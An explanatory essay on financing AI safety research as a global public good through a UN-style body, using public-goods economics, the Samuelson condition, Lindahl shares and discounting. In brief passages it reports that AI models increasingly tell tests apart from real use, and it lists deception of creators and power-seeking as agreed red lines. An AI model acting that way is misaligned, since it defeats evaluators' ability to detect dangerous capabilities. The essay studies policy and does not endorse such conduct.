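# Could a UN-style body finance AI safety at the socially right level?

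## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to do what its developers and users intend), evaluation (testing what a system can and will do), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and security. It does not include general work on making AI more capable. For example, a laboratory might develop a test of whether a chatbot will help a novice make a poison. Once the test is published, developers in any country can run it, and people everywhere become slightly safer, including those whose governments paid nothing towards it.

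The laboratory, or whoever funds it, pays the whole cost of AI safety research, but others share the benefits. Economists expect too little of any such activity to be done. Within a country, the standard remedy is for the government to raise taxes and pay for the work itself, but no world government exists to tax everyone who gains from the research. The question is whether an international public body, like the United Nations (UN) or one of its agencies, could raise enough money to bring spending up to the socially right level. At that level, the last dollar spent buys benefits worth exactly one dollar, counting the benefits to everybody.

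### Public goods and free-riders

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her doing so leaves no less light for him. A global public good benefits people in most or all countries, as slowing climate change does.

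An externality is any effect of a transaction on people who had no part in it. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door even if its owner has never bought honey. Every public good produces beneficial externalities like this, but many externalities come from things that are not public goods.

Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a radio station would cost 150, and Bob and Sally each value it at 100. Its total value to them is 200, so it is worth building. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally, so nobody builds the station. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experiments challenge this prediction to some extent. Many economists nevertheless regard the problem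 as a justification for compulsory taxes. John Stuart Mill had drawn that conclusion about lighthouses in 1848. He reasoned that nobody can make passing ships pay a toll, so nobody will build a lighthouse for profit unless the state pays the builder out of a compulsory levy.

States have no such authority above them. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, from Issues in Science and Technology, the economist William Nordhaus calls this the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 treaty whose signatories recognised one another as sovereign. International law binds a state only with its consent, so even a very large majority of countries cannot legally force a reluctant one to contribute. Any scheme for financing AI safety research across borders has to get states' consent or penalise those that refuse.

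### The risks in question

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to an official shared account of AI's risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN, nominated advisers to it. The report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" effects of wide deployment, such as job losses.

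The evidence is stronger for some AI risks than for others. The use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images is well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is. Criminals and state-linked groups also already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop them, but it is hard to tell how far practical obstacles still hold novices back. The most uncertain risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from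 real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

Experts disagree about much of this, including how many jobs AI will destroy and whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Their estimates of the gravest risks also vary widely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The mean was above 10%, so some respondents must have given much higher figures. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The dilemma is sharper for anyone setting a budget, because the case for spending very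 large sums rests mainly on possible catastrophes, for which the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### What "UN-style" can mean

A UN-style body is an organisation founded by states, open to nearly all of them, and financed and governed by its members. It receives two kinds of contribution. An assessed contribution is a payment that a member state owes under an agreed formula, though no one can collect it by force. Devex's *Inside the finances of the United Nations* reports that the UN's formula for its 193 members takes account of their capacity to pay. A voluntary contribution is a payment whose amount the giver chooses, often for a purpose that the giver names. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) reports that the US administration, in its budget request for 2026, proposed pausing most of its assessed contributions to the UN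 and other international organisations and all of its voluntary ones.

The lightest form such a body could take is a programme inside the UN, like the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UN programmes and funds are financed only by voluntary contributions. According to *UN Funds, Programmes, and Specialized Agencies*, an educational guide from American Model United Nations, a steering committee of member states, usually both donors and recipients, directs the work. A programme is attractive because the General Assembly can create it without a new treaty, but the Assembly cannot require anyone to fund it.

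A specialised agency, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, has its own charter, which each state must accept separately, its own head and almost always a governing board that the members elect. Members owe it assessed contributions, which give it a minimum income that a programme lacks, and they may add voluntary ones. But the charter takes a long time to negotiate, and a state that dislikes the terms can decline to join.

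A treaty fund collects money from states that have agreed to pay for a set purpose, and its board gives grants to others who do the work. One example is the Multilateral Fund under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Such funds typically raise money through replenishments, periodic rounds in which donor states pledge contributions for the next few years. A treaty fund for AI safety would not need to build its own laboratory, since universities, companies and national institutes could apply for grants.

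A club is a smaller group of states that share the cost of something they all want. It falls outside the definition of UN-style because it is not open to nearly everyone, but it is the obvious fallback if a universal body proves impossible. Nordhaus gives the military alliance NATO as an example and says that for a club to succeed, every member must gain more than its dues, and the members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without much loss to themselves. AI safety research fits the last condition badly. A club could withhold its findings from outsiders only by keeping them secret, which would leave other countries' AI systems as dangerous as before. It would therefore need some other benefit that it could reserve for members.

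### How much, who pays, who decides

Arguments about financing often conflate three questions: how much the world should spend on AI safety research, who should pay, and who should decide what to spend the money on. Answering one does not settle the others. Bob and Sally's radio station is worth its cost of 150 whether they pay 75 each or Bob pays 90 and Sally 60. The split depends on what is fair and what each will accept. Similarly, an estimate of the right total for AI safety does not determine whether rich countries, countries with large AI industries or the companies themselves should pay.

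A well-funded body can still spend its money badly. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that many UN bodies respond more to the preferences of donors, mostly Western ones, than to needs on the ground, because donors tie their money to chosen purposes. Who pays then decides, by default, what the money is for. Still, a designer cannot treat the two questions as wholly independent, because a government that pays a large share will want a large say in how the money is spent. If the rules deny it that say, it can tie its money to its own projects or stay out.

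### Where the idea comes from

In a two-and-a-half-page paper in 1954, the American economist Paul Samuelson set out a mathematical theory of what he called collective consumption goods, or public goods. Critics attacked it, but *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) says it "launched" an industry. Samuelson traced the ideas to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years. His paper gave a rule for how much of a public good to provide, which is to keep adding more until the total gain to everyone from a little more equals the cost of providing it. A few years later, Richard Musgrave added the test of whether anyone can stop others from using the good. Samuelson's theory assumed a government that could tax.

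Economists extended the idea of public goods across borders in the late 1990s. In *Global Public Goods*, a UNDP collection, Kaul, Grunberg and Stern (1999) argued that much of what governments did in the name of aid had little to do with poverty. Dealing with the ozone hole, HIV or volatile financial markets was "global housekeeping" and needed a different rationale. *On financing global and international public goods* argues that when nobody can exclude non-payers from a good, it will go unfunded without a push from the public sector. A supranational structure such as the UN or the World Bank could provide that push by collecting fees from its members. The proposal for AI safety applies the same scheme to a different good.

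Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, was early to apply the idea of global public goods to AI. She expected restraint between rival governments to be the hard part. The technical problems alone seemed to her more like asteroid defence, which a single capable country might well pay for in its own interest. If she was right about the technical problems, the case for a common fund is weaker than the term "global public good" suggests.

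In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and an "AI Safety Project" to do technical research. The Project was modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would bring leading researchers together and give them engineers, large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. Ho and colleagues made the public-goods argument only in a footnote, where they remarked that AI safety may be underfunded by default and that the Project would serve as "a site of collective contribution". They did not say how large the contributions should be. They suggested that the Project publish its safety findings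 for everyone and reward members by licensing its other, commercially valuable inventions to them on good terms, which would partly solve the club's problem. They were not sure the Project was a good idea, because companies might refuse to open their models to it and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies developing the most advanced systems.

Jones started with how much to spend. He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk would be justified in most of the cases he modelled, and he ended his paper by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" GPUs are the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he mentioned the chip tax again, along with international agreements and institutions like those that control nuclear weapons. He did not say which body would collect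 the tax or spend the revenue.

Taxes on AI have since become a political issue, at least in the United States. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several proposals, including Senator Mark Kelly's plan for technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental mitigation. It names steady revenue for AI oversight as one of three strong reasons for taxing AI. That is close to Jones's idea, but a national tax for national oversight does not address the international problem.

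### The argument in five premises

The case for a UN-style funder of AI safety research rests on five premises. Each can fail independently, and each failure would weaken the case differently.

1. **AI safety research is a global public good.** If it is not, companies and states can capture most of the benefit themselves and need no common fund. The premise is more plausible for some research than for the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates marginal improvements to established techniques from exploratory work, whose high initial costs and benefits to outsiders make undersupply likely.

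2. **Its right level can be estimated.** An estimate needs figures for the size of the risk, the value of what is at stake and the amount by which a given sum lowers the risk. If nobody can supply them even roughly, an international body might still improve on present spending, but it could not know when to stop.

3. **States acting separately fall short of that level.** Free-riding makes this likely without showing how large the shortfall is. A big country that expects large benefits for its own citizens has reason to pay for a good deal of research alone.

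4. **An international body could raise the difference.** Governments would have to agree to a sum, and then go on paying it through changes of leadership and budget crises. A body that raised only part of the difference could be well worth having, but it would not reach the socially right level.

5. **The body could spend the money well.** It would need able researchers, computing power and access to frontier models, the most capable ones existing at a given time, which private companies mostly own. It would also need a way of choosing projects by how much they reduce the risk, even when its largest contributors would rather see the money spent at home.

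## In what sense AI safety is a global public good

The first premise, that AI safety research is a global public good, is true of only some safety work. Safety work produces things as different as published papers, confidential test results and locked server rooms. A public good is both non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (it is hard to keep anyone out). Something rival and excludable, like a sandwich, is a private good, and something non-rival but excludable, like a satellite television channel, is a club good.

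*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) separates the inputs to safety research from the knowledge it produces. That knowledge is often neither rival nor excludable, but nearly all the inputs are private goods, since an engineer or a chip working for one laboratory cannot work for another at the same time. Uses within a laboratory also compete. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a developer divides its computing power, starts from a split of 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research, and a larger share for safety leaves less for the other two.

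| Product of safety work | Rival? | Excludable? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | No | No | Public |
| An evaluation that needs access to a closed model | No | Yes, by the model's owner | Club, until the testers publish their results |
| A list of weaknesses that is dangerous to publish | No | Yes, while it stays secret | Club |
| Security at one company | Yes | Yes | Private, with benefits to outsiders |
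| A technique that also makes a product sell better | No | Only while it stays secret | Public once published, but companies pay for it anyway |

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one alignment method, which adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data so that the model is more inclined to behave well before its developer trains it further. Because the method is published, a hundred developers can use it as easily as one, and nobody can stop them. But people who never train a model benefit only if developers adopt the method, and developers are less likely to adopt methods that are complicated or make models less capable. Researchers call these drawbacks the "safety tax", and a fund that ignored them could finance public goods that nobody used.

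Evaluations are harder to classify. The design of a test can be public even when the model is closed, meaning that people can use it but its owner does not release the model itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the world will get too few such tests, because whoever pays for one receives only a fraction of its value. The shortage worsens as models improve, since each replacement test needs harder questions. Running a test in depth, however, may require access that the model's owner can refuse. The position paper *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes making each developer publish a small model derived from its large one, so that anybody could do safety research on it. That would turn part of a club good into a public good, provided that what researchers learn from small models also holds for large ones.

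Even a public test is not perfectly non-rival, because heavy use makes it less reliable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a model's score can rise simply because the test questions were in its training data.

Suppose researchers compile a list of forty ways to make a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Ten developers can read the list as easily as one, but attackers could use it too, and each reader makes a leak more likely, so the list should remain a club good. The repairs that developers make after reading it still benefit people everywhere.

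Security at one company is a private good, because a guard at one building cannot watch another. But if thieves steal a dangerous model, people far away may suffer, and a company that considers only its own losses will buy too little protection. Bucknall and colleagues think companies must keep their security measures confidential, but that countries could still develop shared standards and ways for outsiders to check that a company meets them. Those standards would be a public good.

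Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety technique that also improves the product. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Anyone can read how to do this, so the technique is a public good. Companies have still refined it extensively at their own expense because it gives them a better product to sell. Being a public good is therefore not enough to justify a subsidy.

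Club goods, which are excludable but non-rival, may not need a UN-style body either. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) points out that private and common interests are usually easy to reconcile for such goods, because a group can limit them to those who pay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that competing developers coordinate their safety research. A shared list of weaknesses would be an obvious place to start.

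### How contributions combine

Public goods also differ in how countries' efforts combine. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes goods that depend on the total effort of all countries, on the best single effort, and on the effort of the weakest country.

Limiting climate change depends on countries' total effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Testing AI models in many languages is similar. Testers in Kenya will find failures in Swahili that testers in Korea would miss, and the more failures testers find, the safer everyone is. A common fund suits this work because it can pay for testing wherever it is missing. But its members may then spend less themselves. Barrett explains that when one country's effort makes further effort less valuable,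 other countries respond by doing less. If a fund paid for 1,000 tests and its members then cancelled 600 of their own, the world would gain only 400 tests.

The polio vaccines were a best single effort. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both, and doctors now use them around the world. Barrett gives a condition for when one country will pay for such a good. The good costs *C*, and its benefits to each country are *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, starting with the country that gains most. If *B*₁ is greater than *C*, somebody will probably supply the good, perhaps the first country alone. If *C* is greater than *B*₁ but less than the total benefit, no country will pay alone, even though the world would be better off if one did.

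An AI example is formal verification, mathematically proving that a system meets a specification. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues judged the existing methods inadequate for language models. Suppose $20 billion were certain to produce a method that worked. If the United States expected to gain $30 billion from it, it could pay the full amount and still benefit, so a common fund would add little. If the United States expected to gain $12 billion, China $8 billion and the European Union $6 billion, none of them would pay for it alone, even though it would be worth $26 billion to the three together. A common fund could then pool their contributions to pay for it. The fund should concentrate its money on a few large attempts, since in reality nobody knows beforehand which will succeed.

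Research that matters mainly to poor countries is the most likely to go unfunded. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that fell on the world's poorest people. Safety problems that arise mostly in countries without an AI industry could be neglected in the same way.

Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest member, because the disease could spread again from any country that still had it. By Barrett's figures, eradication cost about $100 million more than continuing to control the disease, and it saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. About $350 million of that went to industrial countries, which no longer had to vaccinate. Paying to help poorer countries was plainly in their interest, yet the campaign had barely enough money and nearly failed.

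Protecting dangerous AI models from theft works the same way. Suppose that ten companies in six countries each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If nine have excellent security, a thief will go to the tenth, and spending more on the nine achieves nothing. A fund could pay for better security at the tenth company if it or its government is too poor. If the company is merely careless, a grant would reward its carelessness, and the remedy is a minimum standard with a penalty for breaking it. In Barrett's later classification, which Grace reproduces, enforcement is usually a challenge for weakest-member goods, but not normally for goods that depend on a single best effort.

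That classification also includes goods that depend on mutual restraint, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, and goods that depend on coordination, such as common technical standards. Neither requires countries to share costs. If governments agreed not to build a certain kind of AI system, a safety research fund could not enforce the agreement, though it could pay for ways to check compliance.

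### Who would have to act

Blomquist and colleagues (2025) compared several international statements that treat some part of AI as a global public good, and found that they differ on which part. A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 emphasised safety measures and ways of verifying them. The 2024 Manhattan Declaration emphasised scientific understanding of AI. A working report by Chinese scholars emphasised the ability to govern AI, and a UN advisory body included all of these and more.

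Their main political worry is that a few states and companies hold most of the leverage. Frontier developers decide whether to adopt a safety measure, while most countries only use what others have built. Calling safety a global responsibility could demand too little of the leading developers. It could also annoy poorer countries, which may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development, as many feared emissions limits would. The states with the most advanced AI are also strategic rivals.

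Which countries join a common fund matters more for some safety goods than for others. A group of middle-sized countries could finance a breakthrough in alignment without the United States or China, but it could not make American or Chinese developers use it, and it could not secure their models from abroad. Near-universal membership would bring in money and legitimacy, but a handful of members would still make the most important decisions.

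Blomquist and colleagues add that the leading states may form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. There is a precedent in nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation, because an accidental war would have been a disaster for both. We cannot infer from the definition of a public good how much AI safety states will supply out of self-interest, because that depends on their incentives.

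### Objections

Companies already have good reasons to make their products safe. Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, which makes businesses reluctant to use them for important work, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers. Cristian Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects competition to produce considerable investment in preventing common faults like this, but not in preventing catastrophes. Catastrophes are rare and uncertain, so preventing them gives a company no dependable advantage, and start-ups are under pressure to increase revenue quickly. Bengio and colleagues point to another gap in these incentives, since many victims are not customers. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image is harmed whether or not she has ever paid for AI.

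Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. When the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the combined share was still 70%, but fewer answered "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The survey is suggestive, but it measures experts' opinions, not what companies do. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, though his distinction between common faults and rare disasters does not depend on that proposal.

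A harder objection to answer is that safety research can speed up the development of more capable AI. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They consider some work separable from capabilities, such as detecting harmful content, reporting incidents and building shutdown mechanisms. Other work seems to them tightly coupled with capabilities, including much alignment research and anything that makes systems more reliable. The line is unclear even in their own paper, where they use interpretability as an example of this coupling but later list interpretability tools among the work that researchers might credibly separate from capabilities.

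*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) takes the worry further, arguing that if AI systems will eventually fail whatever anyone does, and safety measures only let them grow more powerful first, the measures make the failure worse. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the first is very strong, and someone who thinks research could prevent the failure altogether has no reason to accept it.

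Some evidence suggests that AI safety can improve without a matching improvement in capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools), found that the two appear only partly correlated. Safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than general improvements in capability would predict. A fund could favour this kind of work. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes funding only projects whose measured correlation with capabilities is below a set limit. The limit can be looser when dangerous systems are still far off, or when the research improves safety much more than it advances capabilities. This rule would be hard to apply because a fund has to choose projects before anyone knows the results, and a strict limit might exclude the most important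 alignment research. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, suggest a less exact test, under which public institutions would support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse.

States also disagree about what counts as safe. One government may regard a chatbot that refuses to discuss a massacre as well aligned, while another calls it censored. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods that prevent a model from helping terrorists can also serve censors, though it does not recommend stopping alignment research. Non-excludability is a drawback here, because whoever publishes a method cannot choose who uses it. A common fund can reduce the problem by concentrating on dangers that nearly every government wants to avoid. The Venice scientists, whose statement Gardels reproduces in *AI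 Safety Is A Global Public Good*, agreed that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Governments might find some of those limits harder to accept than the scientists did.

Finally, many of the harms are local. If a hospital's AI system misjudges which patients need urgent care, the people who suffer live nearby, and their own government has a strong reason to act. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began largely with local or national rules and became international later. This is a good argument against sending every AI problem to an international body. The argument is weaker for models that people can use or copy anywhere, because a government cannot protect its citizens from a pandemic by regulating only its own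 laboratories.

### What needs international public money

International public money makes most sense for research that is safe to publish, that companies cannot profit from, and that is worth more to the world than to any one country. Much of what people call AI safety does not meet all three conditions. Companies should pay for their own security and product reliability, and each government can deal with local harms and decide what a chatbot may say about politics.

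Exploratory research into keeping very capable systems under control meets the conditions best, and Trout expects the market to undersupply it. Some of this research will also advance capabilities, which is a reason to choose projects carefully. Public tests for catastrophic risks also qualify, except where the test questions are themselves dangerous. Security is not a public good in itself, but there is still a case for funding it in countries that cannot afford it, because the weakest point endangers everyone.

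Research on verification has an especially good claim to international funding. It would let governments check statements about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train one. Bucknall and colleagues judged that rival states could work together more easily on verification and shared protocols than on evaluations or infrastructure, partly because much verification research would do little to advance capabilities. The Venice scientists wanted a series of global funds to pay for it alongside safety research. A single rich country could probably afford the work, but its rivals might suspect that it had built in a secret way to cheat. They would have more reason to trust a method they had helped to develop and could inspect.

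## How the socially right level is defined

At the socially right level, the last dollar spent on AI safety research brings the world exactly one dollar's worth of benefits.

In symbols, let *G* be total spending and *B*ᵢ(*G*) the benefit that country *i* gets from it, in dollars. The world's net gain is the sum of all countries' benefits minus *G*. It is largest where a small increase in *G* no longer changes it, which happens when

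*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*

*MB*ᵢ is country *i*'s marginal benefit, or what it gains from one more dollar of spending. *MC* is the marginal cost, which here is one dollar. This rule is the Samuelson condition, from Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper. It identifies the best level only if each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If research achieved little until it reached a certain scale, the condition could hold at more than one level, and finding the best one would require comparing total benefits and costs at each.

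### Why the benefits add up

The condition adds the countries' benefits together because they all use the same research. With bread, nobody else can eat the loaf that you eat. In Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan observes that "your bread" has a marginal value of zero to everyone else. The sum then contains only your own benefit, and the condition becomes the ordinary shopping rule that you buy bread until the next loaf is worth no more to you than it costs.

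Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, explains the same difference with demand curves. For a private good, economists take a price and add up the quantities people want at that price. For a public good, everyone gets the same quantity, so they take a quantity and add up what each person would pay for a little more.

A programme that costs more than it is worth to any one country can still be worth funding when its benefits to all countries are counted. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. On their most cautious assumptions, the reduction is worth about $646 billion to Americans. If the programme cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for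 the United States alone, but a coalition of countries could split the cost so that each gains more than it pays.

Suppose each country's marginal benefit is *b*ᵢ/*G*, where *G* is total spending in billions of dollars. A country with a larger *b* has more to gain, and dividing by *G* makes each extra dollar worth less as spending grows. Three large countries have *b* = 40, 30 and 10, and twenty small countries have *b* = 1 each. The *b*s sum to 100, so the next dollar is worth 100/*G* dollars to the world. That equals one dollar when *G* = 100, so the right level is $100 billion.

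At $50 billion of spending, the next dollar would still bring $2 of benefits. Raising spending from $50 billion to $100 billion costs $50 billion and brings about $69 billion of benefits. Raising it again to $200 billion brings about another $69 billion but costs another $100 billion, so the world would be worse off than if it had stopped at $100 billion.

The rule needs a correction when taxes themselves do damage, for example by discouraging work. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states the rule only for taxes that do not distort people's choices. If raising a dollar cost taxpayers $1.25 in total, the right level in the example would fall to $80 billion.

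### Lindahl shares

The Samuelson condition determines how much to spend in total, but not how to divide the bill. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed that each party pay in proportion to its marginal benefit. In the example, the large countries would pay 40%, 30% and 10% of every dollar, and each small country would pay 1%.

With these shares, every country wants the same total, so no country has to be outvoted. The largest country pays 40 cents of each dollar and its marginal benefit is 40/*G*, so it wants spending to rise until *G* = 100, or $100 billion. A small country pays one cent and its marginal benefit is 1/*G*, so it also wants $100 billion.

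But only the countries know their own benefits, and each does better by understating them. Suppose the second-largest country reports a *b* of 20 when its true *b* is 30. Total spending falls to $90 billion and the country loses about $3 billion in benefits, but its bill falls from $30 billion to $20 billion. A small country has an even stronger incentive to understate its benefits. If it claims to gain nothing, it saves $1 billion and loses about $10 million. Samuelson himself raised this objection in 1954, and he thought it defeated any attempt to charge people according to their stated benefits.

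Economists have since designed taxes under which people do best by being honest about how much they value a public good, but a government has to impose them. Even an honest government may think that the risks of AI are exaggerated, and an international body could not easily distinguish it from a free-rider.

### Lives in rich and poor countries

The *b*s in the example are in dollars, so somebody has to put a dollar value on preventing a death or a disaster. The usual method is to ask what people would pay. If 100,000 Americans would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. That sum is the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more. Someone who lives on $1,000 a year cannot pay anything like $100 for the same reduction, so the method puts a lower value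 on her life, although she may want to live just as much.

Suppose the twenty small countries are poor, and that counting their citizens' lives equally would multiply their benefits by five. Their *b*s then add up to 100 instead of 20, and the right level rises from $100 billion to $180 billion.

However, this holds only if the rich countries pay. If a dollar's worth of safety counts five times as much in a poor country, so does a dollar of tax. If the small countries kept paying 20% of the bill, each dollar of spending would have a weighted cost of $1.80, and the right level would be $100 billion again. How much to spend therefore depends partly on who pays.

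Bergstrom shows that this connection is normal. He imagines two people, Claude and Dorothy, who divide their resources between private goods and one public good, which Claude values more than Dorothy does. If Claude has nearly all the private goods, the right amount of the public good takes up about two-thirds of their resources. If Dorothy has nearly all of them, it takes up about half. If they share the private goods equally, it takes up 60%. The example of the 23 countries avoids the problem only because it assumes that marginal benefits depend on *G* alone, not on a country's wealth. Bergstrom calls that assumption unrealistic because it implies that rich and poor communities would choose the same public goods.

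### People who are not yet born

AI safety research may also protect future generations. The simplest way to include them is to add their benefits to the sum. Jones leaves them out of his main calculation, but when he adds one future generation as large as the present one, the spending he recommends nearly doubles.

Shulman and Thornley advise governments against giving future generations overwhelming weight. Many people reject the premise that it would be an immense moral loss if those generations never existed. Anyone who accepts it may have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting health care to build underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. No democratic government could keep up such a policy. Shulman and Thornley instead say governments should spend on the distant future only as much as living citizens are willing to pay.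 If people cared enough about their descendants to raise every *b* in the example by half, the right level would be $150 billion.

This makes the answer politically usable, but it gives future people no claim of their own. If living citizens stopped caring about future people, the calculation would no longer include them.

### Benefits that come later

Discounting means giving a benefit less value the later it comes. Two reasons for this are that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer to have things sooner. Shulman and Thornley report that some US agencies use annual rates of 2% or 3%, while official instructions also call for calculations at 7%. The choice of rate makes a large difference even over ten years. They value a reduction in risk at $1.27 trillion if it came immediately, but at $646 billion if it came in ten years and were discounted at 7%.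 At 2%, it would be worth about $1.04 trillion.

Suppose the benefits in the example arrive ten years after the spending, and the *b*s have not been discounted for the delay. The right level is then $82 billion at a discount rate of 2% and $51 billion at 7%.

Over longer periods, the choice matters even more. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, discusses a standard formula for the rate, which without uncertainty is

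*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

In this formula, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. *δ* is pure time preference, which measures how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later. If *η* is 2 and growth is 2%, a *δ* of zero gives a discount rate of 4%, and a *δ* of 2% gives 6%. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $20,000 today at 4% and about $3,000 at 6%.

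*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) reports that studies in macroeconomics and finance suggest a *δ* of 2% to 5%, while some economists argue on ethical grounds that it should be zero. Better data would not end the disagreement, because the studies describe how people behave and these economists are arguing about how people ought to treat their descendants.

### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths

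If only the deaths count, a disaster that kills all 8 billion people is 1.6 times as bad as one that kills 5 billion. But extinction also prevents the birth of everyone who would have lived afterwards. Someone who counts that as a loss may think extinction is thousands of times worse than the smaller disaster. They would then want to spend more in total, and to spend more of it on preventing extinction than on smaller disasters.

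Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that Weitzman and his critics, in their debate about climate catastrophes, implicitly and without discussion judge an outcome by people's average welfare, so the number of people makes no difference. Taken literally, that means it would be no loss if half of humanity died painlessly and the rest lived as well as before. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, on which an additional life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed threshold. He finds that this view gives catastrophes less weight.

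### Several catastrophes at once

Even if everyone agreed about values, nobody could work out the right level of spending on AI safety without considering other catastrophes too. Martin and Pindyck show this with an example of two catastrophes, each of which would halve future consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either one, and preventing either would cost 35%. Preventing each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet society should prevent only one.

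Paying to prevent the first catastrophe leaves society poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. Society would give up 60% of its original consumption to prevent both catastrophes, not 80%. Once it has given up the first 40%, preventing the second is worth only a third of what remains, which is less than the 35% it costs.

In their full model, Martin and Pindyck sum this up as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert each catastrophe's benefit and cost into units of welfare, *B* and *K*, and choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

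(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

The best plan can leave out the catastrophe that society would choose to prevent if it could prevent only one. For example, say the first of three catastrophes has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and the other two each have *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25. Preventing only the first scores 1.33 and preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing just the second and third scores 1.41, which is the highest score of any plan.

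Martin and Pindyck also made very rough estimates for seven real dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and floods. By these estimates, a society with moderate aversion to risk should prevent all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With greater aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. AI was not on their list, and adding it could change which of the other dangers society should prevent.

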